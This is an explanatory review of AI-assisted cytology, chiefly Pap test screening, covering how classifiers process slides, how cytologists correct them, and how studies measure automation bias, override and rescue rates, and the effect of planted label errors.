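# AI classification of cell images in cytology: when expert correction helps and when it misleads

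## How cells are classified and where a person can correct the result

Cytology is the diagnosis of disease from loose cells. A clinician brushes them off a surface, draws them out of a lump with a needle or collects them in a fluid such as urine, and a laboratory puts them on a glass slide to be read under a microscope. Tissue pathology uses thin slices that keep the cells in their original layers. A cytology slide loses that layout, so the reader has to judge the cells mostly by their individual appearance. The best-known example is the Pap test for cervical cancer. According to *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep Pap test screening*, George Papanicolaou proposed the test in 1928, and American clinics were using it routinely by the 1960s.

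*Challenges and Opportunities in Cytopathology Artificial Intelligence* (VandeHaar, Al-Asi and colleagues, 2025) traces the first attempts to automate this reading to the 1950s and notes that most AI research in the field has focused on cervical samples. For other samples, Enbom and Liu (2026) count one commercial AI product for urine and describe early work on thyroid and lung cells.

For a Pap test, the clinician scrapes or brushes cells from the cervix, ideally about two weeks after the first day of the last period, according to the IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency. In a conventional smear, the clinician wipes the cells straight onto the glass. In liquid-based cytology, the cells go into a vial of preservative, and a machine later deposits them on the slide as a thin round spot, which is easier for a scanner to image. According to the training site Eurocytology,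 smears must not dry out before fixation, the chemical step that preserves the cells. The laboratory then applies the Papanicolaou stain, a mixture of dyes that makes the nucleus stand out from the rest of the cell. Teaching notes from the EFCS (2013), the European federation of cytology societies, rightly treat sampling as equally important as fixation and staining, because neither a reader nor software can find a lesion on the slide if the brush missed it.

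A cytologist (anyone trained to read cell samples) looks for nuclei that are too large, too dark or irregular. This is hard because there are so many cells to check. Nitta, Sugiyama and colleagues (2026) write in *Clinical-grade autonomous cytopathology through whole-slide edge tomography* that a slide holds roughly 10,000 to 1,000,000 cells, and the abnormal ones may be few, or hidden under other cells. Fatigue and time pressure make the task harder. Abnormal slides are also rare. Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, collected 1,500 consecutive cases from one week at a large American laboratory, of which 1,402 were negative and four showed high-grade changes.

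### The Bethesda categories and CIN2+

Since 1988, most laboratories have used the Bethesda System to report cervical samples. Nayar and Kurtycz (2015) describe the system and its 2014 update. The plain-language definitions below follow the National Cancer Institute's *HPV and Pap Test Results*. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cervical cancer.

| Category | What the cytologist found | Usual finding on biopsy |
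|---|---|---|
| Negative (NILM) | No abnormal cells | No precancer |
| ASC-US | Some squamous cells look odd, for no clear reason | No fixed counterpart |
| LSIL | Low-grade changes, usually from HPV | CIN 1 |
| ASC-H | Odd squamous cells that may be HSIL | No fixed counterpart |
| HSIL | Moderate or severe changes that could become cancer | CIN 2 or CIN 3 |
| AGC | Gland cells that do not look normal | No fixed counterpart |
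| Cancer | Cancer cells | Cancer |
| Unsatisfactory | Too few cells, or blood or mucus over them | None; the woman has a new test |

ASC-US and ASC-H are categories for uncertain findings, so they fit poorly on a scale of severity. A plus sign means "this or worse", so ASC-US+ includes every abnormal result.

The right-hand column is based on tissue samples. After an abnormal result, a doctor examines the cervix through a magnifying instrument called a colposcope and may take a biopsy, which a pathologist grades as cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN) 1, 2 or 3. CIN 1 usually goes away untreated, CIN 2 sometimes does, and CIN 3 calls for prompt treatment. Many studies therefore use CIN2+ as their threshold, meaning CIN 2, CIN 3 or cancer on a tissue sample. *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology* (Stanek-Widera, Borowczak and colleagues, 2026) notes that women in many countries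 now have an HPV test first, and cytology serves mainly to sort those who test positive.

Trained readers often disagree about these grades. *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, reports a trial of Genius, an AI reading system made by the American company Hologic. Teams of one cytologist and one pathologist read slides with an ordinary microscope and no software, and an expert panel supplied the reference diagnosis. In 210 reviews of slides that the panel graded ASC-H, the teams chose ASC-H 55 times, HSIL 56 times, ASC-US 39 times and negative 30 times. They did better on HSIL slides, matching the panel in 505 of 762 reviews and calling 23 negative. The teams therefore rarely called a severe lesion normal, but they often gave it a different grade from the panel's. This disagreement matters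 for software because cytologists also write the labels that classifiers learn from.

### From slide to gallery

A present-day system first scans the liquid-based Pap slide. The cells lie at different depths, so one plane of focus leaves some of them blurred, which is mostly not a problem with tissue slices. Genius photographs several planes and merges the sharpest pixels into one flat image of more than six billion pixels. The scanner of Nitta and colleagues can instead keep 40 separate layers that a cytologist can focus up and down through.

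Next, a detector finds the cells. Nitta and colleagues trained theirs on 242,669 nuclei that people had marked by hand. For each nucleus it finds, the software crops the layer with the best focus. *Needle in a Haystack* (2026), a study of brush samples from the mouth, uses much the same step, with one small square image per cell. A detector reports a cell only when its confidence reaches a set threshold. A low threshold misses few cells but raises many false alarms. *A Multi-Stage Optimization Pipeline for Bethesda Cell Detection in Pap Smear Cytology* (2026) reports that the measure used for tuning favoured a low threshold, and that a modestly higher one removed many false alarms while lowering the score on that measure only slightly.

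A second network then classifies each cropped cell by giving a probability for each class, such as LSIL, HSIL and each kind of normal cell. Nitta and colleagues began with ten classes. False positives fell after they added an eleventh for navicular cells, which are normal cells full of glycogen that can be mistaken for LSIL.

The cell scores then have to be combined into one score for the slide, and the simplest way is to count cells. Nitta and colleagues used the number of cells classed as HSIL to detect slides of HSIL or worse. Someone must choose a cutoff to turn that number into a yes or no. *Assessment of the efficiency and accuracy of an artificial intelligence assistive system* describes the AICyte scanner, which has a separate slide classifier trained on about 43,000 slides with expert diagnoses.

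The software performs less well on whole slides than on single cells. Nitta and colleagues report an area under the curve above 0.99 for LSIL and HSIL cells, but 0.86 to 0.97 for whole slides at four centres, depending on centre and grade. This measure is the chance that the software scores a random abnormal example above a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing. Part of the reason for the drop is that even a low error rate produces many false positives when a slide has many normal cells. Their classifier had a specificity above 98 percent for every class. If it were exactly 98 percent for LSIL, a slide with 50,000 normal cells would have 1,000 of them wrongly classed as LSIL. A confidence threshold removes many of these, though not necessarily all, and a slide with only a few true LSIL cells must still be told apart from a normal slide with the remaining false positives.

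In the last step, the software displays the images it has selected. Genius sorts them into five rows by type of finding, with six tiles per row and six more per row on request. AICyte shows 20 images. Other viewers rank cells by their probability of being abnormal. According to the FDA, a Genius slide carries 5,000 to 100,000 cells, so if each tile held one cell, the first 30 tiles would show 0.03 to 0.6 percent of the sample. Older systems, such as Hologic's 2003 ThinPrep Imaging System, select fields of view for the cytologist to examine (22 per slide for ThinPrep) and don't name a diagnosis.

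### Where a person can step in

The smallest correction is to relabel a cell. In Genius, the cytologist sees an enlarged tile of the cell beside the whole slide, and the tile's row in effect shows how the software classified it. If a cell in a low-grade row looks high-grade to her, she reports it as high-grade. She cannot tell from the gallery how abnormal the software found each cell. According to Hologic's instructions for use, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), the tiles appear in no order of priority, so the reviewer must look at all of them. Her correction changes the report but not the software, because the FDA authorised a locked version that does not learn from use.

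A cytologist can also reject a flagged cell. On a normal slide, rejection is most of the work, because the software fills its gallery with cells even when none are abnormal. In a small FDA-reviewed study, three cytologists judged every gallery tile from 37 slides, each scanned nine times. On the five negative slides, they found at least one abnormal-looking tile in 16 percent of 135 evaluations and rejected every tile in the rest. Rejection is the correction a person is best placed to make, because the evidence is on the screen. However, the cytologist does not see whether similar cells lie elsewhere on the slide, and cannot focus through a thick clump in a flat image.

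The cytologist can look beyond the cells the machine shows her by moving anywhere on the digital slide or fetching the glass, but she does so without any indication of where to look or whether she should. Under Hologic's instructions, she goes to the microscope if she is uncertain after viewing the gallery, but a gallery full of harmless cells gives her no reason to be uncertain. The company's product page, Hologic's *Genius Cervical AI*, presents interpretation from the gallery alone as an advantage. With the older ThinPrep Imaging System, the cytologist similarly reads the entire slide only if any of the 22 fields looks abnormal.

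Abnormal cells can therefore be missed in two ways. The machine may fail to show them, which is a location error, or the person may see them and judge them normal, which is an interpretation error. The FDA lists the two separately among the risks of Genius. In the tile study, cytologists called at least one tile abnormal in all 810 evaluations of the thirty abnormal slides, which suggests that location errors are uncommon. But the study had only five slides per category, drawn from the company's own trial, and a one-in-a-hundred failure could easily not appear in a sample that small.

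With Genius, the person writes the result for the whole slide from scratch. With a slide classifier, she sees a proposed grade and can replace it, which is an override. If the machine was wrong and she is right, the override is a rescue. She has information that the image does not contain, such as the woman's screening history, but she usually cannot see how the classifier got from thousands of cell scores to one grade. In most laboratories, a pathologist then reviews the case only if the first reader found something, so the pathologist can correct a false alarm but never sees the slides passed as negative. Murphy and colleagues had two pairs of readers review the same 1,500 cases with both Hologic systems, and 153 cases reached a pathologist with the older system and 247 with Genius.

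Finally, people can control which slides get read, before anyone looks at a cell. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* (Khalbuss, Pantanowitz and Parwani, 2011) describes the BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler, which scores every slide and archives the negative ones without human review. People can set the rules for such a system or pull a slide back, but they do so from a score or a list, without seeing the cells.

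### Four ways to go wrong

A reviewer makes an omission error when they miss something because the software did not flag it. For example, the gallery for a slide may show thirty harmless tiles but none of the six HSIL cells near the edge of the spot, and the cytologist reports the slide as negative. A reviewer makes a commission error when they adopt a wrong output from the software. For example, the software may classify navicular cells as LSIL, and the cytologist signs the slide out as LSIL.

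Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. A cytologist who skims the first row of cell images, finds the labels plausible and never looks at the other four rows shows automation bias even if every label is correct.

Anchoring, a subtler effect, is the pull that a value seen beforehand, here the machine's answer, has on a later judgement. A cytologist who would have called a group of cells ASC-US on her own might see the label HSIL first, study the cells with care, and settle on ASC-H. Telling her to check harder may not help, because she already checked carefully. Anchoring can also happen without a computer. Khalbuss and colleagues note that knowing the first diagnosis changes how sensitive a second reading is, and Nitta and colleagues cite studies in which knowing a woman's HPV status swayed the reader.

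None of the four can be identified from one wrong report. The 30 reviews that called an ASC-H slide negative in the Genius trial involved no software. A study can attribute an error to the software only by comparing the result with what the same reader, or a comparable one, would have reported without it.

### Two reference standards

A study that tests a classifier needs a reference diagnosis for each slide, which commonly comes from expert consensus or biopsy. In the Genius trial, three teams read each slide independently, and a diagnosis on which at least two agreed became the reference. If no two agreed, the three pathologists looked at the slide together through a microscope with several eyepieces. Studies that use biopsy usually count CIN2 or worse (CIN2+) as positive.

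A panel judges how the cells on a slide look, whereas a biopsy shows what was in the cervix, so the two standards can disagree about the same correction. Suppose the software grades a slide LSIL, the cytologist changes it to negative, the panel calls it LSIL, and the biopsy shows CIN 1. A study that uses the panel as its standard would correctly count her change as a mistake. A study that uses CIN2+ on biopsy would correctly count it as preventing a false positive, because CIN 1 falls below that threshold.

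A slide can also be correctly classified as negative when the woman has a CIN 3 lesion, if the brush picked up none of its cells. Biopsy can be misleading too, because the doctor may sample the wrong spot or a mild lesion may have healed in the meantime. Women with negative results seldom have a biopsy, so it cannot reveal many omission errors. A panel can reach a consensus on every slide, but it reads by the same criteria as the people it is judging and may share their blind spots. Nitta and colleagues found a hint of this when they used HPV status as a third standard. Among slides that cytologists had called negative, those from HPV-positive women contained more cells that the software classed as LSIL or HSIL. People may have overlooked some of these cells, but the cells may also be harmless traces of infection, and HPV status alone cannot distinguish the two.

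The choice of standard also affects how a specificity should be interpreted. Stanek-Widera and colleagues report on software that sorted ASC-US cases by their risk of CIN2+, with a specificity of 49.7 percent. It flagged about half of the women who had no CIN2+. This result is better than it looks because a cytologist had already found atypical cells on every one of those slides.

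## What corrections add and remove, in numbers

Once a study has chosen a reference standard, every slide counts as abnormal or normal. Four rates, two for the abnormal slides and two for the normal ones, are then enough to measure the effect of a reviewer's corrections.

### Overrides and rescues

Start with the abnormal slides. The machine flags a share Se of them, which is its sensitivity. The reviewer then drops a share o of these correct calls, and each of those overrides turns a hit into a miss. The machine fails to flag the other 1 − Se, and the reviewer rescues a share r of them. This gives

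Final sensitivity = Se × (1 − o) + (1 − Se) × r

Subtracting Se leaves the change that the reviewer made, which is (1 − Se) × r − Se × o. It is positive only when

r / o > Se / (1 − Se)

If Se is 90 percent, the right-hand side is 0.9 / 0.1, so the rescue rate must be more than nine times the override rate, because the reviewer sees nine correct calls she could wrongly change for every miss she could correct. This threshold is 4 at a sensitivity of 80 percent, 19 at 95 percent and 99 at 99 percent.

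Normal slides follow the same pattern. Call the machine's specificity Sp, the share of its false alarms that the reviewer clears c, and the share of its correct normals that she wrongly flags w. Then

Final specificity = Sp × (1 − w) + (1 − Sp) × c

and corrections help when c / w > Sp / (1 − Sp). At a specificity of 85 percent, c must be about 5.7 times w. A reviewer can usually manage that, because false alarms are the errors she can see, whereas to flag a normal slide wrongly she has to find something suspicious that the machine passed over.

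These formulas are arithmetic, so they hold in any study. But o and r must be measured by experiment, and they depend on more than the reviewer. For example, if a laboratory lowers the machine's threshold, the machine misses fewer slides, but the ones it still misses are probably the hardest, so r would probably fall.

When an AI has a large advantage over its users, they may also lose the habit of correcting it. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call this a "dominance trap" in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, which derives general conditions under which a person and an AI together beat either one alone and applies them to seven clinical case studies. In the formula, a rise in Se would then both raise the ratio the reviewer has to reach and lower her r.

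### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory receives 10,000 slides, of which 400 are abnormal. The machine has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 85 percent. The reviewer wrongly clears 5 percent of the abnormal slides the machine flags, catches 10 percent of those it misses, clears 70 percent of its false alarms, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the normal slides it classifies correctly.

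| Slides | Machine alone | Reviewer's changes | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal, called abnormal | 360 | drops 18, rescues 4 | 346 |
| Abnormal, called normal | 40 | gains 18, loses 4 | 54 |
| Normal, called abnormal | 1,440 | clears 1,008, adds 82 | 514 |
| Normal, called normal | 8,160 | gains 1,008, loses 82 | 9,086 |

Sensitivity falls from 90 to 86.5 percent, and specificity rises from 85 to about 94.6 percent. The reviewer rescues misses at twice the rate she overrides hits, but she still loses a net 14 abnormal slides. To break even, she would have to rescue 18 of the 40 misses (45 percent), or keep her current rescue rate and override no more than four hits.

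Overall accuracy, the share of all slides called correctly, rises from 85.2 to 94.3 percent because normal slides outnumber abnormal ones by 24 to 1. The reviewer spared 926 healthy women a false alarm but wrongly changed 18 abnormal slides to normal. That may well be worth it if all 18 were ASC-US, but probably not if they were HSIL.

An abnormality rate of 4 percent is close to that in real screening. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on cervical cancer screening participation* reports that 5.9 percent of 78,802 samples in Catalonia were abnormal in 2020, as were 2.7 percent of the samples from women aged 55 to 65.

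### One miss in 205

The invented rescue rate of 10 percent may be less unfair to a trained cytologist than it looks, because abnormal slides are much rarer among those the machine called normal than among those it flagged. Of the 1,800 flagged slides, 360 are abnormal, or one in five, compared with 40 of the 8,200 called normal, or one in 205. According to *Informatics applied to cytology*, United States rules limit a cytologist to 100 Pap slides in an eight-hour day. At that pace, she would need 82 days to read only the slides called normal, and she would come across a lesion the machine had missed about every second day.

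Real figures vary with the machine and its threshold. In *AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists via excluding cytology-negative slides*, software classified 29,625 cervical slides as negative, and cytologists graded about 1.7 percent of them ASC-US or LSIL. That figure excludes any abnormal slides the cytologists missed.

Psychologists have studied two reasons why people miss rare things. One is time on task. In 1948 Norman Mackworth showed that people watching for occasional brief signals reliably detect fewer of them after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the research that followed in *The vigilance decrement*. Later researchers disagreed about whether tired observers see less well, demand more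 evidence before they respond, or stop looking for a while. According to Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, the cause is still unsettled.

The results of vigilance experiments apply only partly to cytologists. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments vanish, while a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on.

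The other reason is rarity itself, and the evidence for it is closer to screening. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate for targets in simulated luggage scans rose fourfold when researchers cut the share of scans containing one from 50 to 1 percent. Two groups who worked in cervical screening, one in Boston and one in South Wales, showed the same effect when they judged photographs of cells in which abnormal ones were either common (50 percent) or rare (2 or 5 percent). The Boston group missed 17 percent of abnormal cells when they were common and 30 percent when they were rare. In South Wales the figures were 27 and 42 percent.

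Signal detection theory describes an observer by two numbers: discrimination (d′), or how well she tells targets from everything else, and criterion, or how much evidence she needs before she calls something a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion became much stricter, but their discrimination did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The average shift may be somewhat too high, since small studies reported the largest shifts. But bigger drops in prevalence produced bigger shifts, and few of the experiments went below 1 percent, so the average may be too low for a prevalence of one in 205, or about 0.5 percent.

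A stricter criterion makes sense when almost all the slides are normal, as the invented example shows. The reviewer there rescues 10 percent of misses and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal slides. This corresponds to a d′ of about 1.04, on the usual assumption that the evidence follows two normal distributions with equal variance. If her discrimination stayed the same but she relaxed her criterion enough to rescue the 45 percent she needs to break even, she would also flag about 12 percent of normal slides, or nearly 1,000 instead of 82. Telling her to be more suspicious would undo most of the gain in specificity.

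The main doubt about applying these experiments to the laboratory is that participants in many of them learn after every image whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in those studies. A cytologist seldom learns so quickly that she missed something, so the experiments may overstate the effect.

In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) showed people images of white blood cells, some of them blasts, whose presence is often a sign of leukaemia. They reduced the share of blasts from 50 to 20 percent without telling anyone. With feedback, both the 21 medical professionals and the 25 novices became stricter, the professionals less so. Without feedback, neither group changed. But the professionals who began without feedback were already strict, perhaps because blasts are rare in their work. Lyu and colleagues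 also cite experiments in which people who knew that targets were rare became stricter without any feedback. A cytologist who knows that the machine has called a slide normal likewise has reason to expect few abnormal cells.

The effect also appears in routine work, at least in radiology. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session. Radiologists had missed a much larger share of the cancers during routine screening than they did in that session.

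Cytology laboratories had a similar problem before AI, when a second person rescreened slides that the first had passed as negative. Rescreening found only about 30 percent of the missed slides when any atypical squamous cells counted as abnormal, and none when only higher grades counted.

### What a study has to report

To calculate o and r, a study needs the machine's own answer and the final report for each slide, compared with the same reference standard. To show the machine's influence, it also needs the reviewer's unaided answer. Campagner and colleagues set out the eight possible combinations, which look like this for an abnormal slide:

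| Reviewer alone | Machine | Final report | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds it | Finds it | Abnormal | Hit kept |
| Finds it | Finds it | Normal | Override, although both were right |
| Misses it | Finds it | Abnormal | Hit kept, thanks to the machine |
| Misses it | Finds it | Normal | Override; she kept to her own wrong answer |
| Finds it | Misses it | Abnormal | Rescue |
| Finds it | Misses it | Normal | Negative consultation |
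| Misses it | Misses it | Abnormal | Rescue that neither would have made alone |
| Misses it | Misses it | Normal | Missed throughout |

Overrides in the second row do happen. In the data discussed in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, physicians who agreed with a correct AI still switched to a wrong diagnosis in 3.9 percent of cases.

The reviewer's unaided answers also roughly limit r. If she and the machine together seldom find a lesion that each would miss alone, she can correct few of the machine's misses beyond those she would have caught unaided. A cytologist who finds 80 percent of abnormal slides unaided would catch 32 of the 40 machine misses if her errors were independent of the machine's. If both miss the same slides because the abnormal cells are faint or sparse, she might catch only a few.

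von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, explain why the unaided answer has to come from the same case. When a person's answer matches the machine's, nobody can tell whether she relied on it or reached the same view herself. Weight of advice, the corresponding measure for numerical estimates, needs a first estimate for the same reason.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. Twenty asked for a decision both before and after the advice, but only two studies tested people with relevant expertise. The most common measure, used in 16 studies, was the accuracy of the final decision.

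Final accuracy isn't enough to work out o and r. Suppose the invented reviewer finds 80 percent of abnormal slides without the machine. A trial comparing her with and without it would correctly report that AI raised her sensitivity by 6.5 points, even though her corrections made the machine's result 3.5 points worse.

In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, a study of stroke on brain scans, five readers averaged 74.6 percent sensitivity alone and 90.6 percent with AI, while the AI alone reached 94.1 percent. By the formula, the readers dropped between about 4 and 10 percent of the AI's correct calls. These totals don't narrow down the readers' rescue rate, which could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, because the AI missed only about ten of the 170 strokes.

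Studies can avoid this by separating the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did so for non-medical questions on which the AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance.

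Better correction does not guarantee better final accuracy. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8 percent, against 85.0 percent with a person) because the AI raised more false alarms at its chosen threshold.

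The last difficulty is the small number of misses. In the invented laboratory, the machine makes 40 misses in 10,000 slides. If the reviewer rescues four of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for r runs from about 3 to 24 percent. Researchers therefore usually add abnormal cases, but this makes misses easier to find than they are in practice, where abnormal cases are rare.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* measured how much this matters for mammograms, using 758 examinations, half of them with cancer. In routine screening, radiologists had found 64 percent of these cancers, with a specificity of 96 percent. Other radiologists, who read the same examinations as a set, found 84 percent, with a specificity of 67 percent. With AI support, they found 78 percent, with a specificity of 85 percent. Their overall accuracy thus rose from about 75 to 81 percent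 with AI, but they found 295 cancers instead of 318.

The AI alone found 261 of the cancers, so the radiologists working with it must have caught at least 29 percent of the ones it missed. But half the examinations in that set showed cancer, and a cytologist who sees one missed lesion in 205 slides would probably catch a smaller share.

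## Experiments that planted wrong cell labels

A machine's own misses are too rare to count easily, but researchers who plant errors in its output know where every one is. Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Are fast labeling methods reliable?*, which remains the most direct test of correction on cell images. The result does not depend on the quality of the software available in 2020, because the researchers made up the machine's answers themselves.

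### Ten experts and three tasks

Two of the three tasks were veterinary cytology, on cells from the lungs of horses. In the asthma task, ten pathology experts sorted cells into five types that look clearly different, such as mast cells and lymphocytes. In the lung-bleeding task, they graded macrophages, which take up iron after a bleed, on a five-step scale by how much stained iron each held. The third task, from tissue pathology, was to find dividing cells in skin tumours from dogs, where such cells are rare and experts often disagree about them.

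Each expert first labelled the images unaided. After a two-week break to help them forget the images, the experts received the same images with labels already in place and corrected them. The researchers told them that a computer had generated the labels, but these were actually the reference labels with deliberate errors added. In the asthma task, the researchers changed the type of 15 cells and deleted the labels of five others. In the bleeding task, they deleted cell labels on five images, raised every grade by one on five more, and added ten false or duplicate marks across another five. In the tumour task, they deleted the labels of 149 dividing cells, a fifth of the total, and marked 149 other cells as dividing.

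| Task | Agreement with the reference, unaided | Agreement after correcting labels | Seconds per image, unaided | Seconds per image, correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma cells | 0.73 | 0.84 | 106 | 15 |
| Lung-bleeding grades | 0.47 | 0.59 | 51 | 45 |
| Dividing cells | 0.43 | 0.70 | 338 | 111 |

The experts therefore did better in every task when they corrected labels. They did worse on the cells with planted errors:

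| Planted error | Put right when correcting | Same cells right unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma: wrong cell type | 78% | 86% |
| Asthma: cell deleted | 78% | 84% |
| Bleeding: grade too high | 57% | 59% |
| Bleeding: cell deleted | 10% | 28% |
| Dividing cell deleted, hard to spot | 18% | 26% |
| Dividing cell deleted, medium | 26% | 43% |
| Dividing cell deleted, easy to spot | 41% | 66% |

The asthma figures are based on few cells. Ten experts each judged 15 changed cells, for a total of 150 judgements, so the gap between 78 and 86 percent is about 12 judgements. The gap for deleted cells is about three. Either gap could be due to chance. The results for dividing cells are much more reliable because they are based on nearly 1,500 judgements of each kind.

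The largest effect came from the cells falsely labelled as dividing. The experts left 71 percent of the most obvious false labels in place, 77 percent of the medium ones and 84 percent of the most convincing. Working alone, they had marked only 14, 17 and 26 percent of the same cells as dividing. The planted labels raised the error rate by 57 to 60 percentage points across the three levels.

These are commission errors, while the deleted marks led to omission errors. The deletions did the most harm on easy dividing cells, which the experts were best at finding on their own. They found two-thirds of these cells unaided, but only 41 percent when other cells were marked and these were not.

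### Why the average rose anyway

Agreement with the reference rose because most of the supplied labels were right. The tumour images held about 745 true dividing cells, and the doctored list contained 596 of them plus the 149 fakes. An expert who accepted the list unread would share 596 cells with the reference, out of 894 that appear on either list, for an overlap of 0.67. The experts scored 0.43 unaided and 0.70 after correcting the list. If the study's measure of agreement works like this overlap, as its description suggests, nearly all the gain came from the supplied labels rather than the experts' corrections.

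The break-even rule for rescues and overrides also applies to single cells. The doctored list had a sensitivity of 80 percent, so the experts' corrections could raise it only if their rescue rate was more than four times their override rate. They restored about 28 percent of the deleted cells on average, so their corrections raised sensitivity only if they dropped less than about 7 percent of the true cells on the list. Marzahl and colleagues do not report what percentage they dropped.

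Two features of the design probably make the corrected labels look more helpful than they were. Everyone worked unaided first, so they had practice by the second round. The supplied labels also came from the same source as the reference labels used for scoring. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, measured how much this kind of overlap can matter, though with school students and knee X-rays. With help from a classifier trained on a public archive's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4 to 65.3 percent when scored against the same archive's labels. A new panel of one radiologist and two trainees called 23 of the 50 images undecidable. When the other 27 were scored against the panel's labels, accuracy rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, which could be chance. The panel members often disagreed with each other, so their labels are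 an alternative standard rather than the truth, but the measured benefit clearly depended on whose labels were used for scoring.

The gain in speed depended on how quickly an expert could see that a label was wrong. In the asthma task, a lymphocyte marked as a mast cell stands out, so the experts could check an image at a glance. Iron content rises gradually, and the neighbouring grade nearly always looks plausible, so checking a grade takes about as much work as choosing one. The planted grades also did little harm (the experts were right 57 percent of the time, against 59 percent unaided), which is consistent with the experts grading each marked cell afresh. They seem to have looked much less at the unmarked cells, since they restored only one deleted cell in ten.

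The labels also made the experts' results more alike. In the asthma task, their scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 unaided and from 0.82 to 0.86 with the labels. Marzahl and colleagues welcome this as better repeatability, but some of the agreement was on planted errors. If ten people label dividing cells alone and about one in five falls for a given fake, a majority vote removes it. But if all ten correct the same list and more than three-quarters leave the fake in place, the majority keeps it, and adding more reviewers of that list does not help.

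### Hiding the first answer

Several groups that build cell datasets know of this problem and now hide the first label from the second reader. For *Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* (2022), one expert searched tumour images for dividing cells and lookalikes, and a detector then searched for cells she might have missed. A second expert classified all the candidates again without seeing their labels. *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (2023), which describes the successor dataset, explains that the unlabelled second vote guards against confirmation bias and the detector guards against overlooked cells.

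In *Dataset on Bi- and Multi-Nucleated Tumor Cells* (2021), a pathologist went through 32 slides of dog tumours and marked 10,381 cells with two nuclei. A detector then proposed 66,585 more candidates, of which reviewers accepted 9,602, so the pathologist had found only about half of the final total. The researchers deliberately set the detector's threshold low, so that most candidates would be wrong and the reviewer would not get into the habit of accepting them. However, the experiments on rare targets suggest that a reviewer who rejects six out of seven candidates may become too strict.

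*Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (2026), a newer dataset of dividing cells, also uses a chemical marker. Technicians washed the ordinary stain off each slide and applied an antibody that highlights dividing cells. The antibody helps the experts but can bias them, because it marks some cells that do not look as if they are dividing. A third expert settles disagreements.

Other groups accept the risk in order to work faster. *From Data to Diagnosis* (Höfener, Kock and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of more than 28,000 labelled bone marrow cells from children with leukaemia. The first expert chose a class for each cell, taking a median of three seconds. The second looked at galleries of cells that all had the same label and picked out any that did not belong, taking 1.2 seconds per cell. The two agreed on 87.8 percent of the white blood cells, and further votes settled most of the rest. The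 final label differed from the first expert's for 5.6 percent of all cells.

Höfener and colleagues acknowledge that the gallery may cause confirmation bias. Their data cannot show how much, because no second expert classified the same cells without seeing the first label. The first labels also came from people, and reviewers may treat a machine's label differently. The study is relevant to cytology because its gallery shows similar cells side by side, much as present-day Pap test viewers do.

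If hiding the label is impractical, a researcher can try to subtract its effect afterwards. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), which deals with general images, uses a simple model of the bias. Suppose that a share δ of the votes accept whatever class the software proposes, and that the rest accept it only as often as they would have chosen it themselves, which is B. The observed acceptance rate A is then δ + (1 − δ) × B, so

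B = (A − δ) / (1 − δ)

Applying the same formula to Marzahl's figures gives a δ of about 0.66 for the most obvious fakes (A = 0.71, B = 0.14) and about 0.78 for the most convincing ones. The experts behaved as if they had accepted two-thirds to three-quarters of the false marks without judging them. The formula cannot show whether they skipped these cells or looked at them and persuaded themselves that the marks were right.

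Machine labels can also help, particularly people with less training. In *NuCLS* (2021), a study of cell nuclei in tissue, suggestions improved the accuracy of non-pathologists' labels (an area under the curve of 0.95, against 0.92 without suggestions). Pathologists were less easily swayed, and their labels agreed closely with their own earlier ones whether or not they saw suggestions. *NuCLS* did not plant errors, so it provides little evidence about how pathologists treat wrong suggestions, despite its apparent conflict with Marzahl's result.

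### What the next classifier learns

Corrected labels often become training data, which can carry a missed error into the next version of the software. Marzahl and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to recognise dividing cells. A classifier trained on one expert's unaided labels reached an average accuracy of 0.84. One trained on a single expert's corrected labels, which still contained most of the planted errors, reached 0.90. Combining the unaided labels of several experts gave only 0.87. Giving more weight to cells that more experts had marked raised this to 0.88, but the same weighting made no difference with the corrected labels, probably because the experts who corrected them already agreed.

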